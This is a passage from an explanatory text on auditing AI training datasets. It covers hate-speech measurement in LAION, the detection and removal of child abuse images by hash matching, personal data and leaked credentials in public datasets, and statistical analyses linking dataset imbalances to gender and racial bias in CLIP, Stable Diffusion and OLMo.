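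Having people read a sample of the flagged documents is usually more efficient. In the example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 83 hateful ones, which gives an estimate of 900,000 hateful documents among all those flagged, give or take 190,000. Elazar and colleagues corrected their count of phone numbers in LAION-2B's captions this way. A search pattern found 14.7 million matches, but only 7% of those checked were real phone numbers, and many of the others were product or property codes. The corrected count was about 1 million.

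This method does not measure what the classifier missed. In the example, one unflagged document in 9,891 is hateful, so a reader could read thousands of unflagged documents without finding any hateful ones. Reading a purely random sample instead avoids the classifier's errors, but a sample of 1,000 documents would contain one hateful document on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 documents, or 1,600 hours of reading at a minute each.

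### Hate speech in LAION's captions

Early audits of image datasets focused on labels. Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails from MIT, and ImageNet, a dataset central to image recognition in the 2010s, both took their categories from WordNet. WordNet is a database of English words that includes slurs. Audits in 2019 and 2020 drew attention to offensive labels for people. MIT withdrew Tiny Images, which Díaz and colleagues list among the datasets retired after audits. ImageNet's creators removed many of its categories for people.

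LAION's datasets pair images with alt text instead of fixed categories. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked whether hateful alt text was more common in LAION-2B than in the smaller LAION-400M. They randomly sampled 100,000 rows from each of the 160 files across the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million rows from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B.

They scored the captions with pysentimiento, a free toolkit with a classifier for misogyny and racism. It gives each text three probabilities, for being hateful, for targeting specific people and for being aggressive. Their Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a threshold t:

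HCR(t) = 100 × (captions scoring above t) / (captions sampled).

The main version of the measure counts a caption if any of its three scores is above 0.5. The rate was 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M (about one in 336) and 0.344% in LAION-2B (about one in 291).

That is an increase of about 15%. For the more cautious "nearly 12%" in the paper's abstract, Birhane and colleagues compared the top of the 95% confidence interval for LAION-400M (0.304%) with the bottom of the one for LAION-2B (0.341%). LAION-2B also had the higher rate at every other threshold, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

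Classifier error is harder to rule out. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), a longer version of the study, prints some captions with their scores. Some describe sexual violence, but a joke about burning a man's trousers scored 0.517 for aggression and a T-shirt slogan scored 0.559 for targeting, so both would count as failures at the 0.5 threshold. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless captions, its errors would make up two-thirds of the rate for LAION-400M. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% in LAION-400M and 0.25% in LAION-2B, perhaps because LAION-2B had more slogans and jokes, those errors would account for the whole difference between the two rates. Birhane and colleagues encourage others to repeat the comparison with different classifiers, and say they know of no research on how pysentimiento handles varieties of English.

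If the increase is real, dataset size alone can't explain it, although Birhane and colleagues conclude that "scale exacerbates hateful content". A random tenth of LAION-2B would have about the same Hate Content Rate as the whole, so the increase must come from how LAION collected or selected the additional pairs.

LAION lowered its CLIP cut-off for English pairs from 0.30 in LAION-400M to 0.28 in LAION-2B. The LAION-400M team had considered 0.28, which often seemed acceptable, but chose the more conservative 0.30 after people had compared texts with images. Birhane and colleagues mention two possible causes of the higher rate of harmful content in LAION-2B: the looser cut-off and a heavier reliance on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. LAION published the similarity score of each pair, so an auditor could discard the LAION-2B pairs below 0.30 and measure the rate again. If it dropped to the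 level of LAION-400M, the cut-off would be the likely explanation.

The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that this particular expansion brought in a higher proportion of flagged captions. Their number grew much more than their proportion, from about 1.2 million to 8 million. The smaller dataset would also have been a poor guide to the larger one, because even the upper end of the LAION-400M estimate predicts only 7.1 million flagged captions in LAION-2B.

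LAION supplied a safety score with each image, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and recommended removing images that score 0.5 or more. A classifier computes this score from the image alone. Birhane and colleagues found that it correlated weakly with pysentimiento's scores for the caption (0.227 for hateful text, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Among pairs that passed the image filter, 0.24% still had captions with a hateful score above 0.5, compared with 0.344% before filtering, so roughly two-thirds of these captions remained. Some of them described sexual violence against women but were paired with an inoffensive image. A filter would have to check both the text and the image to catch such pairs.

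The audit covers only English captions, which make up less than half of LAION-5B. Pysentimiento also handles Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, but those languages account for only about a sixth of the dataset's multilingual part.

### Dead links, changing versions and human reviewers

LAION stores captions in its own files but only links to the pictures, so dead links affect audits of the pictures but not of the captions. If websites delete abusive images sooner than other images, a later audit will undercount the harmful material the models were trained on. A link can also start leading to a different picture from the one LAION matched with the caption.

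Duplicates also affect the count. Elazar and colleagues found that 54% of LAION-2B's captions are exact duplicates of another caption, and "Front Cover" alone appears about a million times. An auditor can count every copy or count each distinct caption once. Counting every copy is closer to what a model is trained on if its developers don't remove duplicates. The two counts could differ greatly because of a single abusive caption on a heavily copied product page.

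Different versions of a dataset can be hard to match up. The English part of mC4, a later and larger dataset than C4, came from a superset of the same crawl data, yet Elazar and colleagues found that exact copies of C4 documents make up only 0.04% of it. They suspect the formatting differs, since one changed space stops two texts from matching. Datasets can also disappear. LAION withdrew LAION-5B after an investigator found child sexual abuse images with the help of hash matching, which compares the fingerprints of files with those of known material. It later released a cleaned version. Ruckdeschel and colleagues report that earlier search indexes, including the one for *What's In My Big Data?*, are also either no longer public or available only to people who host them themselves.

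The error formulas leave out the harm that human review can do to reviewers. People who check flagged material may spend hours looking at abuse, and social media moderators have developed post-traumatic stress from similar work. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by moderators in the United States. Birhane and colleagues put content warnings on their papers and blurred some of the published images by hand. Auditors can also shrink images, remove their colour, or limit shift lengths, although blurred or shrunken images are harder to judge correctly.

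## Illegal and private material found in training datasets

Images of child sexual abuse, scanned passports and working passwords in a dataset can harm people even if nobody trains a model on them, because anyone who downloads the dataset can get them. Hate speech, by contrast, matters mainly for what it might teach a model. Abuse images are also unusually hard to confirm, because most auditors cannot legally view them.

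### Checking for abuse images without viewing them

In the United States, it is a federal crime to view, search for or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even by accident. Most American institutions are not allowed to view it even to verify a finding, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). People had complained about suspicious entries in LAION-5B since at least 2022, but the evidence remained anecdotal.

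In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel used hash matching to measure child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training data. He was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the abuse of online technology. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images they have confirmed as abusive. The main American list belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that receives reports of such material and passes them to the police. Its analysts review each image at least three times before adding the hash to the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

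There are two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash identifies an exact file, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized copy gets a similar hash. Software counts images a and b as a match if

d(h(a), h(b)) ≤ t,

where h is the perceptual hash, d measures the difference between two hashes, and t is a threshold. A higher t catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that happen to have similar hashes.

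Thiel described the procedure to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The Stanford team submitted web addresses from the dataset to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. The team then sent the addresses of any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully view the images. C3P confirmed each match or identified it as something else. NCMEC also provided cryptographic hashes for a separate check.

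The investigation found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, or one for every 5.8 million entries in LAION-5B. C3P confirmed matches only "where possible", so the other 2,218 were not necessarily false positives.

The count of 1,008 confirmed abuse images is a lower bound, because hash lists cover only images that the authorities have already found, and about 30% of the links the team checked were dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as the rest, there would originally have been about 1,440. Thiel expected them to disappear faster, and guessed that the true total was two to five times what the team found.

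### Withdrawing a dataset that others have copied

LAION took LAION-5B offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, and withdrew LAION-400M as a precaution. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months.

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. It had obtained 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organisation, and more from Thiel. LAION compared them with cryptographic hashes it had computed for its own images in early 2023, so its staff never had to open a suspicious link. They removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. The three lists produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, more than 2,236 in total, presumably because some links matched more than one list.

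LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to abuse images known to its partners, and argues that many of these links were probably dead. This is a reasonable estimate of what someone downloading the dataset in 2024 might have received. It is less useful for estimating what earlier models trained on, because a link that was dead in 2024 may have worked in 2022. Nor is it an upper limit on all the abuse images that LAION-5B ever linked to, because cryptographic hashes miss altered copies and no list includes images that the authorities have yet to find.

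Thiel had warned that a public record of exactly which links LAION had removed would amount to a directory of abuse images. When LAION published a corrected dataset, it therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries. Anyone with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which few entries were illegal.

LAION could only ask others to do this. Each user had downloaded the pictures separately, so no central organisation held the images or knew where all the copies were. Cleaning the dataset also does not change a model that has already trained on it. Thiel recommended that developers and hosting sites withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and estimated that thousands of models were probably based on that version. Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face around the time of LAION's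 re-release, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

### Whether the images changed what models produce

The Observatory announced its findings under the headline *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, a stronger claim than a count of links can support. Stability AI, the company behind most versions of Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B. Thiel said that the first versions were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including images that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. Some versions were therefore very likely trained on abuse images, but this is an inference from the dataset and the developers' choices.

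There is much less evidence about how these images affect a model's output. A model can combine concepts it learned from separate, lawful images, so its ability to produce abusive pictures does not show that it trained on any. Thiel wrote that the images found had probably influenced the output somewhat, but that their number did not necessarily mean the influence was drastic. Thiel was particularly concerned about repeated copies, which could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. These are informed judgements, since the Stanford study did not compare models trained with and without the images. That would require training a model on illegal material, so researchers have instead varied the proportion of other kinds of unsafe image in training data.

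A study led by the computer scientist Ana-Maria Cretu found that removing images of children from training data provides only limited protection against text-to-image models generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) (reported in Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*).

Victims have reason to want the images removed regardless of how the images affect models. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation told 404 Media that removing such images from anywhere on the internet, including datasets, matters enormously to the children in them.

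### Amazon's million reports

Companies that keep their training data secret can check it themselves. In 2025 Amazon scanned data from the public web for known abuse images before training its models. It removed 1,098,047 suspected items and reported them to NCMEC. Amazon later had people review the items, and the reviewers confirmed only 4,376, about one in 250. Amazon (2026) told the US Senate that it had retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

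Amazon set a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything. It says it scanned "billions of pieces" of content. If it scanned two billion, it wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 1,800, but abuse images were much rarer than that.

Before that review, many people had misunderstood what Amazon was reporting. In July 2025 the *New York Times* published NCMEC's count of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, up from 67,000 in the whole of 2024. The newspaper ran the story under a headline saying that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and none of those were about AI-generated images.

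The reporting form was partly responsible, as the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explained in January 2026 (*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*). Companies ticked its single "Generative AI" checkbox for AI-generated images, but also for users' requests to a chatbot and for photographs of real victims in training data. The newspaper published a correction saying that the total also included attempts to create images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction omitted the main explanation, which was the scanning of training data.

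NCMEC later published a breakdown of the reports for the whole year, in its annual report and in *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

| What the AI-related reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse images in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse images in other companies' training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse images | more than 182,000 |
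| Other exploitation involving AI, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | more than 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn had concluded in January that reports of AI-generated abuse images were "very low-volume". The third row of the table suggests that this understated the volume, although many of those reports concern attempts. The 12,000 reports in the second row are also surprising, because an NCMEC official told Bloomberg in January that other companies made only "a handful of reports" about AI. The figure is nearly three times Amazon's confirmed total, but NCMEC doesn't say how many of the reports people have checked.

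Amazon's reports also omitted where an image had come from, who had shared it and whether it was still online, so NCMEC couldn't ask a website to remove it or help the police look for the offender or the child. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, called the reports "inactionable" in the Bloomberg investigation, which The Star also published as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*.

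Amazon said it had obtained the data from external sources and did not have these details. It added, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned NCMEC about this in 2024. Missing source information also prevents anyone from checking whether other companies collected the same images from the same site. Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed images, and NCMEC says the company's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

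Amazon removed the items before training, so its figures describe the web data it collected, not the data its models learned from. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had also found and reported suspected images in training data. Anthropic said it scans its training data but has not reported any such images from it. Without access to the data, outsiders cannot tell whether these differences come from the companies' sources, their thresholds or how thoroughly they searched.

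### Personal documents, faces and locations

While LAION was cleaning its dataset, Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch sent the organization 399 links to photographs and other material that might expose children's private information. None of the material was illegal. LAION said only some of the links led to private information, but it removed every link that matched Han's list.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched more systematically for personal information in DataComp CommonPool. They used the full version, with 12.8 billion image-text pairs, of the collection in Hong's earlier study of CLIP filtering. CommonPool's developers released it for academic research and warned that it probably contained sensitive data, but its licence does not prohibit commercial use. People have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets more than 2.2 million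 times.

The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million pairs. They used software to read text in the pictures and to flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers. Many flags were wrong, so they checked the flagged items by hand before counting them. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. Some documents belonged to children. One caption gave the full name and medical condition of a child pictured unconscious in a hospital bed.

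They made their most careful estimate for résumés and cover letters. A keyword search produced 3,634 images that they could download, of which 805 showed a legible document that was not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news article with the same name and at least three other matching details, such as an employer or a graduation year. Because the sample was one-thousandth of the dataset, the estimate for the whole is

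1,000 × (168 ± z√168), with z ≈ 2.5,

or between 136,000 and 200,000. The value of z is higher than the usual 1.96 because the researchers adjusted for making several estimates at once. Their headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of this range. The true number is probably higher, since the search missed résumés without the English keywords and people without a public profile.

Some of the résumés listed home addresses, disabilities or criminal records. Others included information about third parties, such as referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth. Applicants intend these details for employers, but a copy on an image-sharing site may stay online after the applicant deletes the original.

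CommonPool's developers tried to protect people's privacy by making the download software blur faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and manually checked the faces that the software's own detector had missed. They estimated that at least 100 million images in the full dataset contain faces that the software does not blur. Users can also turn the blurring off. Image metadata can reveal personal information too. About 102,000 images in the team's larger sample had location tags, and 28.6% of those they re-examined gave precise coordinates, which suggests that about 29 million images in the whole dataset do.

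Removing a picture from the web only partly solves the problem. When the researchers downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, but CommonPool still contained the captions, including any names in them. When a person found their medical records through LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION did not host any itself. European data protection law covers publicly accessible personal information, while California's law exempts much of it.

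All of these findings are about what the datasets contain. Hong and colleagues note that a model does not necessarily output personal information from its training data, but other researchers have extracted such information from ChatGPT and have made image generators reproduce training pictures almost exactly.

### Passwords and keys that still work

Text and code datasets also contain credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give people and software access to accounts. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes a 2026 search of every public dataset on Hugging Face. Its author, Dylan Ayrey, works for Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked credentials and so has a commercial interest in the result. The scan covered about 815,000 dataset repositories and finished without errors on about 670,000 of them. It found 221,303 different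 working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

This method can check each result with the service that issued the key to see whether it still works, which isn't possible with a hate speech classifier. The count should therefore include few false positives, although only Truffle Security has published figures from the scan. Hugging Face has separately confirmed that it uses the company's scanner on its platform. Ayrey also writes that one credential gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, but leaves the evidence for a later article.

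Fewer than 1% of the datasets contained a working credential, but those included some of the most widely used datasets. The Stack, a large collection of computer code, and its copies contained 51,571 working credentials, and the Dolma family of datasets contained 28,110. Developers spread credentials by building new datasets from old ones, and 44% of the credentials appeared in more than one dataset. One key appeared in 1,131 datasets, the most of any, after someone pasted it into a ChatGPT conversation that was later included in a public collection of chat logs.

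Anyone who finds such a key can use it without training or prompting a model. Of the 349 working GitHub tokens in the scan, 223 would let a stranger change the owner's code, which other people's software sometimes depends on. Hugging Face already emails people when it detects a working credential in their uploads, but many do nothing. A key's owner can disable every copy at once by revoking it, but people whose faces or home addresses are in CommonPool have no equivalent remedy.

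## Statistical links between dataset content and model bias

Researchers test for an association between a dataset's content and a model's behaviour by comparing the two across many concepts, such as occupations. This takes far less computation than retraining a model and can cover thousands of concepts, but it can't show that the data caused the bias.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M came without labels for the gender or ethnicity of the people in its pictures, so Girrbach and colleagues had to create them. An object detector drew a box around every person it found, 276.8 million in all. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels didn't reliably match human labels below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. In a manual check of 200 images, 82.5% had correct boxes, 10% had a box around something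 that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

To label gender, the team had three AI models sort 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. It selected 100,000 of these boxes and used most of them to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole dataset. The classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxed images held back for testing. This figure overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the team had chosen almost all of those images on the basis that the three models agreed on them. On two existing datasets with their own gender labels, accuracy was 95% and 90%.

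Race and ethnicity were harder to label. The team used seven categories and searched the captions for country names and other terms related to each. The same three models labelled 7 million of the matching images, and the team trained a second classifier on the boxes where all three agreed. It was 87.4% accurate on boxes held back from training.

Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For race and ethnicity, average agreement was 0.638 between a person and the classifier, and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore did about as well as a second person, but two people often disagree about a stranger's ethnicity. The two labellers disagreed most about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. For gender, the classifier never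 confused men with women, though it sometimes guessed from clothing when the people answered "unclear". All these labels describe how someone looks in a picture, and may not match how that person identifies.

By these labels, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. The classifier could not assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of the boxes.

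### Who appears with crime words

Girrbach and colleagues used the labels to find out who appears in images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words. For each group they calculated

Δ = (group's share of the crime-word images / group's share of the whole dataset) − 1.

Men's share was 57% higher than expected. The share of people labelled Black was 51% higher, and that of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher. The shares of Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people rose by 13% to 20%, and those of White and East Asian people fell by 22%.

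A rise of 206% means that a group's share roughly triples, for example from 2% to 6%, so most people pictured with crime words could still be White. The word search also doesn't distinguish suspects from victims, detectives or actors in crime series. The classifier learned the Middle Eastern category from pictures whose captions named related countries and terms. If many were news photographs of conflict, it may use weapons or uniforms to predict ethnicity, which would inflate that group's link with crime words.

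The associations are a fact about LAION-400M's captions and labels, and don't show that a model has learned them.

### Comparing the dataset with the model

To test for a link between the data and models, the team needed one number for the data and one for the model for each of about 2,600 words. Most came from a list of social roles and occupations compiled for a study of gender in online images, and the rest from a list that includes more general terms, such as adjectives. The team left out words that appear fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M.

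For the data, the team took every image whose caption contains the word and kept those that show only women or only men. The measure b is the share of these images that show women.

For CLIP, it measured whether the model places the word closer to pictures of women or of men. If F is a set of test pictures of women, M a set of test pictures of men, and cos(x, c) the cosine similarity between picture x and word c, then

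d(c) = [mean of cos(x, c) over F − mean of cos(x, c) over M] / standard deviation of cos(x, c) over F and M together.

A positive d means that CLIP associates the word more with women. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all words on the same scale.

Here is the calculation for "nurse", with invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 images with "nurse" in the caption show only women or only men, and 8,500 of them show women, so b = 0.85. Suppose also that there are only six test pictures. Their similarities to "nurse" are 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25 for the women, and 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22 for the men. The two means are 0.26 and 0.23, and the standard deviation of all six values is about 0.017, so

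d(nurse) = (0.26 − 0.23) / 0.017 ≈ 1.8.

The researcher repeats this for every word, plots d against b, and fits a straight line. If the line is d = 4b − 2, it predicts 1.4 for "nurse". In this example, the model associates nurses with women somewhat more strongly than the line predicts.

Image generators allow a more direct test. The team prompted two early versions of Stable Diffusion with "A picture of a" followed by each word. It aimed for 100 usable images per word, each showing one person whose gender another AI model could identify. It then calculated the share that showed women. Both versions were trained on data from LAION-5B, so the comparison assumes that LAION-400M has similar proportions.

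### What an R² of 0.64 means

R² measures how well the line fits:

R² = 1 − [sum of (actual d − predicted d)²] / [sum of (actual d − average d)²].

R² is 1 if every word falls exactly on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than guessing the average for every word. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.64 and 0.57 with pictures from two other collections. For Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. Results were similar for 12 CLIP models, and lower for the list with more general words.

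These values are the basis for the statement that co-occurrences predict 60–70% of gender bias. The percentage refers to the variation in bias between words. An R² of 0.64 leaves 36% of the squared error, so the typical error for a single word is 60% (the square root of 0.36) of what it would be without the co-occurrence data. How often women appear with a word therefore helps predict the model's bias, but the prediction for any one occupation is still quite uncertain.

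R² also doesn't measure how biased the model is overall. If an image generator showed women in every occupation exactly 20 percentage points less often than the data did, R² would still be 1.

Girrbach and colleagues observed that the imbalance in the data and the bias in the model rise and fall together, but they did not change the data to test whether one causes the other. If pictures of women captioned "nurse" also tend to contain hospital wards and pastel uniforms, the model may have learned the bias from those details instead. Removing the imbalance that the team counted might then reduce the bias by much less than 60–70%. It might reduce the bias by more if the same change also corrected related imbalances that the model had learned from.

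The team tried to do the same for race and ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few words appear often enough with people who aren't White. If only 2 of a word's 100 usable images show Southeast Asian people, one wrong label would change the measure for that group by half. The inconclusive results don't show that racial imbalances affect models less. The team suggests testing the effect of these imbalances with rebalanced data instead.

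### The bias amplification paradox

Some researchers have reported that models exaggerate the biases in their training data. This is puzzling, because training rewards a model for matching the data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated it for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. For each occupation they compared the percentage of women in generated images, G, with the percentage in training images, T:

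amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

In one example, women appear in 25% of the training images captioned "engineer" but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average amplification across all the occupations and four prompts was 12.57 points.

However, the prompts never mentioned gender, whereas 59.5% of the training captions did. Caption writers were more likely to mention a person's gender when it was unusual for the job. They mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. For engineers, women appear in 40% of the training images whose captions mention gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. A prompt for "an engineer" resembles the captions without gender words, and women also appear in 10% of the images the model generates from it.

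Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were progressively more like the prompts, and finally used the training captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
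| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The figure in the last row is low partly because many of those captions specify a gender. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions that don't, which is a fairer estimate. Some amplification also remained in the fourth row, mainly for particular prompts. It was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of", so a researcher who tried only one prompt could have found either little amplification or a lot.

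Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the comparison, not from the model. A user who types "engineer" and gets images of men nine times out of ten is affected the same way in either case, but the difference matters for deciding what to fix. A developer who balanced the total number of male and female engineers could leave the images whose captions lack gender words as lopsided as before. The same mismatch probably affects the R² values for LAION-400M, since Girrbach and colleagues counted all captions containing a word, including those that mention gender.

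### CLIP models trained on 400 million and 2 billion pairs

LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B seem to offer a natural test of whether bigger datasets make models more biased. The open-source project OpenCLIP has published CLIP models of the same design trained on each dataset. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 of these models on photographs of 597 people who had consented and stated their own race and gender. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt. Each model matched each photograph with one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

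The table gives the percentage of men labelled "criminal" by a small model with 151 million parameters and a large one with 428 million.

| | Small model, 400M pairs | Small model, 2B pairs | Large model, 400M pairs | Large model, 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5% | 79.6% | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| Latino men | 98.1% | 51.0% | 1.9% | 71.2% |
| White men | 89.2% | 33.3% | 8.1% | 61.3% |
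| Asian men | 88.9% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 28.9% |

With more data, the large model used the label much more often and the small model used it less. The large model's rate for Black men rose by 65 percentage points, a sixfold increase, which the paper's abstract gives as an increase "by 65%".

With the larger dataset, the share of Black and Latino men whom the large model labelled "criminal" rose by about as much as the share labelled "suspicious person" fell, so the change was mostly from one derogatory label to another. Women fared worse than men, as the share labelled "human being" fell by 15 percentage points for Black women, 41 for Latina women and 56 for White women.

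The effect of scale also depends on whether one measures how often the model uses the "criminal" label or how unequally it does so. In the large model, Black men were 1.5 times as likely as White men to get the label with the smaller dataset and 1.3 times as likely with the larger one. In the small model, the ratio rose from 1.1 to 2.4. These changes are the reverse of the result for frequency. Birhane and colleagues warn that a different choice of labels, wording or model could easily flip the results.

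Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, measured inequality directly. For two groups, their Max Skew is

(higher rate / lower rate) − 1.

If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminals, the skew is 0.12 / 0.08 − 1 = 0.5. Researchers calculated this skew by gender and by race for crime-related labels and for negative adjectives about a person's warmth and assertiveness. They used two sets of photographs, one of faces and one of people in everyday scenes.

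When the dataset for the OpenCLIP models grew to 2 billion pairs, the skew rose in 14 of the 24 comparisons in the paper's results table and fell in 10, which contradicts the paper's statement that every measure got worse. Max Skew is also unstable when a label is rare. If a model applies a label to 4 people in one group and 12 in another group of the same size, the skew is 2.0. Moving two people from the larger count to the smaller would lower it to 0.67.

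Al Sahili, Patras and Purver also compared OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on 400 million undisclosed image-text pairs, with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M. They concluded that the source of the data matters more than its size. Their table gives this some support, since changing the source altered the skew scores by 0.64 on average and enlarging LAION altered them by 0.40. It is less clear whether LAION data reduced or increased gender bias. They report in the abstract that it improved gender fairness but report the opposite in the results section, and in their table the large model's gender skew for crime on the face photographs rises from 0.23 with OpenAI's data to 2.18 with LAION's.

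The two research groups therefore disagree about whether the harm comes from scaling the dataset, as Birhane and colleagues argue, or from its contents, as Al Sahili and colleagues argue. Neither comparison can settle the question. LAION-2B differs in more than size, because LAION had also loosened its CLIP cut-off, as Birhane and colleagues had pointed out in 2023. The models may also have differed in batch size and number of passes through the data, and OpenAI and OpenCLIP trained their models separately.

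Other studies suggest that both the composition and the size of a dataset may matter. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained image generators on controlled datasets and found that the proportion of unsafe images, not their number, determined how often the models produced unsafe output. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that the size of a CLIP model's dataset predicts how closely its judgements of people from their faces resemble human ones. More data may let a model learn subtler associations even when the proportions stay the same. Researchers could separate the effects of size and composition by training one model on all of LAION-2B, another on a random 400 million pairs from it, and a third on LAION-400M, with identical settings.

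### Measuring associations in text

In text datasets, researchers count how often words appear together. Raw counts can mislead because some words are common everywhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Dodge and colleagues used to study C4's blocklist, corrects for this by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the actual count to the count expected by chance.

Suppose a collection has a million sentences, with "he" in 100,000 of them, "she" in 50,000 and "manager" in 1,000. If the words were unrelated, "manager" would appear with "he" in about 100 sentences and with "she" in about 50. If the actual counts are 200 and 100, both are twice what chance predicts, so both PMI values are log₂ 2 = 1. "Manager" appears with "he" twice as often as with "she", but the PMI values are equal because "he" is twice as common as "she" in the whole collection. An auditor interested in how often a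 model will write "he" after "manager" probably wants the raw counts. PMI is more useful for finding jobs that are unusually male for that collection.

Girrbach and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the topics most strongly associated with each combination of gender and ethnicity in LAION-400M. The topics for Middle Eastern men included firearms and the military, while those for White women included pregnancy, flowers and surfing. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that a language model tends to favour a stereotyped sentence more strongly when its key words have a higher PMI in the training data.

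### From pretraining text to an assistant

In *How Far Can Bias Go*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender associations through the training of OLMo 7B, an open predecessor of Olmo 3. They took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the model's pretraining corpus, and counted gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then generated more than 3 million long-form responses about people in these jobs from three versions of the model: the pretrained model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on pairs of better and worse answers.

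In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and the most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%. Dolma under-represents women compared with US employment statistics, and the pretrained model under-represented them further. The model's results correlated strongly with the corpus for every prompt type and setting tested.

Post-training changed this pattern. The table shows, for a few kinds of work, how far the share of women is from half on average. A score of 0 means an even split, and 0.5 means only one gender appears.

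| | Dolma | Pretrained model | After example answers | After answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
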